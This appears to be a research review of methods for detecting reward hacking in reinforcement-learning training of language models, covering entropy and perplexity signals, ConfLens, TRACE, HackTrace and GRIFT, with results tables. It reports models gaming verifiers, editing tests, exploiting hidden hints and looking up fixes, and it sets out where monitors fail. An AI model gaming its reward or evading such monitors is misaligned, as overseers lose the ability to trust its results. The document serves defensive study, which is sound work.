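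*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. In one case the agent downloaded the latest version of matplotlib, a plotting library, and read the relevant file there. The developers cleaned up the environments and added training examples based on the hacks they had seen. They also used adversarial screening to search for weaknesses and found many exploits that the clean-up had not covered. An alarm based on training curves could not have revealed these exploits, because they had not yet appeared in training.

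Other teams check for exploits during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model examined every submission that passed the tests, along with the verifier, and that any submission it judged to be a hack received no reward. Other judges searched whole groups of attempts for suspicious passes or for similar code that had received different grades. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a log of each attempt's commands, network connections, opened and edited files, and final code.

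Verma noticed some suspicious behaviour in the coding agent's logs. The agent had tried to run commands that change whether files can be modified, which could have damaged the environment or interfered with the tests. For the search agent, Verma built a log of every episode's queries, retrieved documents and answers, and argues that it would have exposed the hacking in the five-part reward.

In these accounts, the developers describe finding exploits by looking at what the agent did, and they don't mention using entropy. They may never have checked it, so entropy could still have changed. But the choice of whether to look up the fix would leave only a weak signal. A choice between two options has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, which averages about 0.00003 nats per token over an attempt of 20,000 tokens. Entropy could fall more if the agent then copies the fix, because copied text is easy to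 predict, but programmers also copy code from elsewhere in a project for legitimate reasons.

Action logs can also mislead. *The Verification Horizon* found that, after developers secured the environments, attempts involving suspicious behaviour, such as searching the project's history or tampering with tests, passed less often than attempts overall. Counting such behaviour would have flagged many attempts that gained nothing from it. To measure successful exploits, an engineer has to check which flagged attempts passed and whether the suspicious behaviour was the reason.

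## Measurements on single prompts and single responses

Measuring entropy for each prompt or response can reveal a drop that the batch average hides. But these measurements are more sensitive to prompt difficulty, because a model's honest answers to easy questions also have low entropy.

### Which prompts an exploit should affect

Some exploits, such as rigging the test function in a programming task, earn reward however hard the problem is, while an honest method earns reward only on problems the model can sometimes solve. This suggests the hypothesis that such an exploit lowers entropy on many prompts at once, including those the model cannot solve honestly, whereas learning lowers it first on prompts the model can sometimes solve.

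GRPO gives some reason to expect this, because a group of responses produces a gradient only if its rewards differ. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. Under a sound verifier, only about 0.16% of groups of sixteen contain a success, so the model learns almost nothing directly from that prompt. If the verifier has a loophole and 1% of responses use it, about 15% of groups contain an exploit, and the prompt produces a gradient roughly ninety times as often. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, nearly every group produces a gradient under either verifier, so the loophole makes less difference.

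Entropy on the hard prompt may rise before it falls, as it does whenever a rare response becomes more likely. It can also fall without any exploit, because all prompts share the same weights. A model that learns how to lay out an answer on easy problems will also be more certain of the layout on hard ones. Hao and colleagues found that entropy measured on training prompts generalizes well to unseen data such as test sets, so a fall across many prompts is probably normal. The hypothesis must therefore be that entropy on unsolvable prompts falls further in a hacking run than in a paired run without hacking.

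Partial evidence supports the half of the hypothesis about learning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) divides prompts by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. In two Qwen models, familiar, low-perplexity prompts had lower entropy and higher reward throughout training, and they sooner reached the point where every response in a group was correct. Cui and colleagues' finding that the covariance behind entropy loss is larger on easy prompts also fits the hypothesis. But a model cannot always solve a familiar prompt, and lower entropy on familiar prompts does not show that entropy fell there first.

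The part about exploits is still conjecture. To test it, researchers could sort prompts by how often the model solves them before training, then compare entropy on the hardest ones in paired runs.

But an engineer with such a sorted list would have a simpler signal. A model that suddenly passes dozens of problems it had never solved deserves a closer look whatever its entropy. The test would also miss some exploits because they begin on only a few prompts, like the problems that hastened onset in the simulator built by Deng and colleagues.

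### Two meanings of "prompt entropy"

Jin and colleagues tracked what they call prompt entropy, which they distinguish from response entropy. They give no formula, but they appear to measure it on the prompt's own tokens. As the model reads a question, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and prompt entropy would be the average uncertainty of those predictions. A model may predict the words "Find the value of" with high confidence and still be very uncertain about the answer.

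They found that prompt entropy falls more inside the training domain than outside it by comparing AIME 2024 questions with prompts from IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. GRPO does not train a model to predict its prompts, so the fall was presumably a side effect of changes to shared weights. The comparison does not test the hypothesis about solvable and unsolvable problems.

Prompt entropy also poorly predicted which problems the model could solve. Jin and colleagues computed accuracy on each prompt from 64 responses. Across three mathematics benchmarks, the rank correlation between prompt entropy and accuracy averaged 0.0745 and stayed small throughout training.

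Entropy collapse was also associated with overconfidence in single responses. The more entropy a run lost, the more GRPO narrowed the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. Jin and colleagues varied the entropy term in the objective from −0.001, which rewards low entropy, through zero to 0.001 and 0.002. Overconfidence was worst at −0.001 and mildest at 0.002, and the settings ranked in the same order for entropy collapse. Confidence therefore gives a detector less information after a collapse, even in a sound run.

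### Certainty about memorized answers

The effect of training on certainty can also differ between parts of a text. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards, which do not depend on the quality of the reasoning and may be random or even favour wrong answers. The model still improved on MATH-500, and they argue that it had memorized many of the test's answers before this training and learned to retrieve them.

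Their measure was perplexity rather than entropy. For a given text of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln π(y_t))

Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are, while perplexity measures how badly they fit a particular text. If a model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats and the right token's perplexity is 10. If the wrong token's probability rises to 0.99, entropy falls to 0.06 nats but the right token's perplexity rises to 100.

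Yan and colleagues measured perplexity before training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell steadily, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked answers, both perplexities remained high. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose on every benchmark.

This is a reason to measure the answer separately, since a few answer tokens hardly affect an average over the whole text. It is weaker evidence for using the answer's perplexity as an early warning. The perplexity measurements cover a run with incorrect rewards but no paired run with correct ones, and sound training should also make correct answers less surprising to the model. Computing the answer's perplexity also requires knowing the correct answer. The model was not hacking its reward in the strict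 sense, because its test score rose.

Chen and colleagues found improvements from spurious rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and argue that memorized test answers cannot explain all of the improvements.

Yan and colleagues also built a check for single prompts. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, scores each prompt for signs of a memorized answer. If the score is high, the software halves the activity of the 50 neurons the probe ranks as most relevant. They tested the check on 128 MATH-500 questions the model had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. It intervened on 79 of them, and 19 answers became wrong. It did not intervene on any of 30 recent competition problems or 100 LiveMathBench problems.

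The check seems to find answers that depend on memory, but it requires the model's weights and examples of leaked questions. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model's answer went from wrong to right during training, which would also include questions the model had really learned to solve.

### When a response commits to its answer

A model that takes its answer from a hint knows the answer before it has done any reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this to detect what they call shortcut reasoning. Their framework, ConfLens, tracks confidence in the final answer as the reasoning proceeds. Their preferred measure of confidence is the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS), which works as follows:

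1. Split the written reasoning into steps and cut it off after each one.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, which forces the model to answer immediately.
3. Compute the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, and put a minus sign in front so that higher values mean more confidence.
4. Plot this confidence against the share of the reasoning completed, and take the area under the curve.

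In the invented example below, the reasoning has five equal steps, and the area is the average height of the curve.

| Entropy (nats) after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut response | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Honest response | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −1.01 |

Both responses end with the same certainty, but the shortcut response had already reached it after the first step. The area therefore separates them, while entropy at the final answer would not.

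DACS uses only the first token of the answer. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits and the model divides its probability between 12 and 17, the first token is "1" either way and its entropy is close to zero. DACS would then wrongly indicate a firm commitment to one answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Explicit hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one. The model has no special training.
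- **Implicit hint:** GRPO trains the model on prompts that contain the answer without saying so. In mathematics the answer appears as the question's index number, and in code it comes at the start of the prompt.
- **Reward bias:** GRPO trains the model with a faulty verifier. In mathematics it also accepts any answer divisible by 5, and in code any answer containing a "2".

A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or loophole in place but failed without it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses the same kind of test, and its method, TRACE, is one of the two baselines. TRACE also cuts the reasoning short and forces an answer, but it samples several answers at each cut and measures how often they earn the reward. The other baseline is GPT-4o, which reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine.

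The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags.

| Setting | ConfLens AUROC | TRACE AUROC | ConfLens F1 | TRACE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
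| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.622 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.928 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.602 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.637 | 0.601 | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.627 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.774 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.658 | 0.384 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.738 | 0.522 |

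The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.904 for reward bias in mathematics in a separate comparison, so small differences in the table mean little. ConfLens performs about as well as TRACE in mathematics and better in code. It is also faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics question compared with 3.82 for TRACE. All the methods did worse in code, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to longer answers. This weakness is serious because many of the exploits found in practice are in code.

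The results depend heavily on the confidence measure. In mathematics, measuring the probability of the correct answer at each cut gave an AUROC of 0.947 with implicit hints but only 0.100 with reward bias, where the shortcut leads away from the correct answer. Asking the model whether its answer would pass gave AUROCs from 0.283 to 0.467 in mathematics, below chance because the model reported less confidence when it was taking a shortcut. DACS requires neither the correct answer nor an honest self-report.

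ConfLens compares responses from the same model and does not monitor a training curve for warning signs. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a labelled validation set, so an engineer must already have labelled examples of shortcuts. When they applied ConfLens to successive checkpoints with implicit hints, detection was harder when the model was just starting to use the shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

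### Honest answers to easy questions

Most language models can answer "What is 7 + 5?" before writing any reasoning. If asked to show their work, they would commit to the answer immediately and then explain it, so ConfLens would probably flag the response. At the invented example's threshold of −0.3, an honest response whose answer entropy stayed at 0.1 nats would count as a shortcut.

The published mathematics results provide little evidence about this problem, because Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging questions. But their labels make the test harder in one respect. Shortcut responses come from questions the model fails without the hint or loophole, while honest ones come from questions it can solve. The honest responses were therefore probably to easier questions, yet they still tended to commit later.

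Averaging the score over a whole training run creates a related problem, because questions become easier for the model as it learns. In the sound run in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, TRACE's score stayed flat or fell, so learning does not always lead to earlier commitment. But that was one run, and a model trained for longer on the same kind of problem might come to know more answers immediately.

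Low entropy during the reasoning is usually a good sign. In *EDIS*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked token entropy through responses to mathematics problems. Correct responses tended to have low, smooth entropy, while incorrect ones had 1.7 to 3.6 times as many spikes. Keeping the eight responses with the steadiest entropy out of 128 per problem raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 29.9% to 54.5%.

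Zhu and colleagues' result shows how many honest responses a detector of smooth, confident text would flag, although they did not test exploits. They also suggest giving steady correct responses more weight in training. If the verifier marks exploits as correct, this weighting could reinforce the ones that the model writes most confidently.

The best way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare responses to the same problem. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent based on Qwen3-8B, using a monitor that reads the activations the agent computes as it writes code. They measured how often the monitor scored a shortcut attempt above an honest response to the same problem, then averaged over problems. The best version of the monitor reached 0.997, where 0.5 is chance, and took 8 milliseconds.

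That version also uses features of the finished code and tests. In the test problems where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of shortcut attempts did so, and these edits are visible without reading any activations. The monitor also needed far more labels than ConfLens. Its training set had 133,009 agent runs on 375 problems, and another language model labelled most of the data. The result is not direct evidence about entropy, but the same test design would suit an entropy score well, since a score that works only because exploits and honest responses occur on different problems would drop to chance.

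### Gradient fingerprints on early checkpoints

Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT) addresses the period that is hardest for ConfLens. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a response exploiting a loophole would change the model's weights in a different direction from an honest response, even if the two texts look alike.

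The method computes the gradient that would make each response more probable. To save time, it uses only a small set of added weights in the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most. A random projection compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers, and the method then scales the result to length 1. K-means clustering divides the responses into two groups. A judge, which is a language model in these experiments, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is honest. Each remaining response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

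One test resembles the implicit-hint setting, with the answer to a mathematics question disguised as a problem number. The table gives results for successive checkpoints. The last two columns show the share of each group that was honest according to tests with a wrong hint.

| Training step | GRIFT F1 | F1 from clustering activations | Honest responses in "honest" group | Honest responses in "hacking" group |
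|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 47% | 4.5% |

In the early steps, TRACE reached an F1 of at most 0.53, and a language model that read the reasoning reached 0.43. TRACE's 0.902 in the ConfLens experiments came from a model trained until it had learned to exploit the hint. A detector's results on a fully hacked model therefore seem to be a poor guide to how early it can give a warning.

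GRIFT's early F1 scores need some caution because F1 depends on how common each class is. In one of the paper's comparisons at step 5, 261 of 370 mathematics responses were honest. Labeling every response honest would score 0.83 on the honest class, while labeling every response a hack would score only 0.46 on the hacking class. A score of 0.77 is therefore impressive only if it is for the hacking class. The group shares are easier to interpret. At steps 5 and 10, about a third of the responses in the "hacking" group were honest.

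By step 20, 92% of responses were hacks and F1 had fallen to 0.16. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that k-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between the two groups when honest responses are rare. They consider late detection less important, which is reasonable for an early warning. But an engineer doesn't know the hacking rate in advance, and a low score from GRIFT could mean that a response is honest or that nearly all responses are hacks.

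A run with no exploits is also a problem, because K-means would still divide the responses into two groups, perhaps by topic or difficulty. The judge would then have to recognize from 32 responses that neither group was hacking. The detection tests used models trained in settings where a loophole or lucky guessing could earn reward, so they do not show how often the judge would raise a false alarm on a run without exploits.

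The method did help repair a model. Wang, Pham and colleagues took the mathematics model from step 10, when its true accuracy was 30.5%, and fine-tuned it on responses that GRIFT judged honest. Accuracy rose to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% using TRACE and 32.0% using a random sample of responses that had earned the reward. Continuing the original training instead reduced accuracy to 5.7%, and a model trained without the loophole reached 48.4%.

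### What each method requires

| Method | Outside information | Extra computation | Access needed | Honest answers to easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response entropy by prompt | Solve rates from a trusted check | Several responses per prompt | Token probabilities | Would look like exploits |
| Perplexity of the answer | Correct answers | One pass over the text | Token probabilities | Would probably look memorized |
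| ConfLens with DACS | Labelled responses to set a threshold | One forced prediction per reasoning step | Token probabilities | Probably flagged |
| TRACE | Labelled responses and a verifier | Several sampled answers per cut | Ability to continue a cut-off response | Probably flagged |
| GRIFT | A judge's reading of 16 responses per group | One gradient per response | Weights | Depends on what separates the groups |
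| HackTrace | Many labelled agent runs | Very little | Internal activations | Less likely, since it works within single problems |

A team that trains its own model has the weights and activations, so access is rarely the obstacle, but computing time may be. The GRIFT paper gives an average runtime of 2.82 minutes per response, which would make it impractical to check every response in a large run. ConfLens uses little enough compute that a team could run it on a sample at every checkpoint.

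The need for labels is harder to meet. For hints and faulty verifiers, researchers label a response by removing the loophole and checking whether the response still passes, but an engineer who can do this already knows the loophole and should repair it. These methods are therefore most useful for loopholes that nobody has found yet, where a threshold set on one exploit has to work on another. GRIFT comes closest to meeting this need because its judge is not told the loophole in advance. The judge is also GRIFT's weak point. In the programming test at step 150, it approved every response it read from the "honest" group, but only about 55% of that group were honest.
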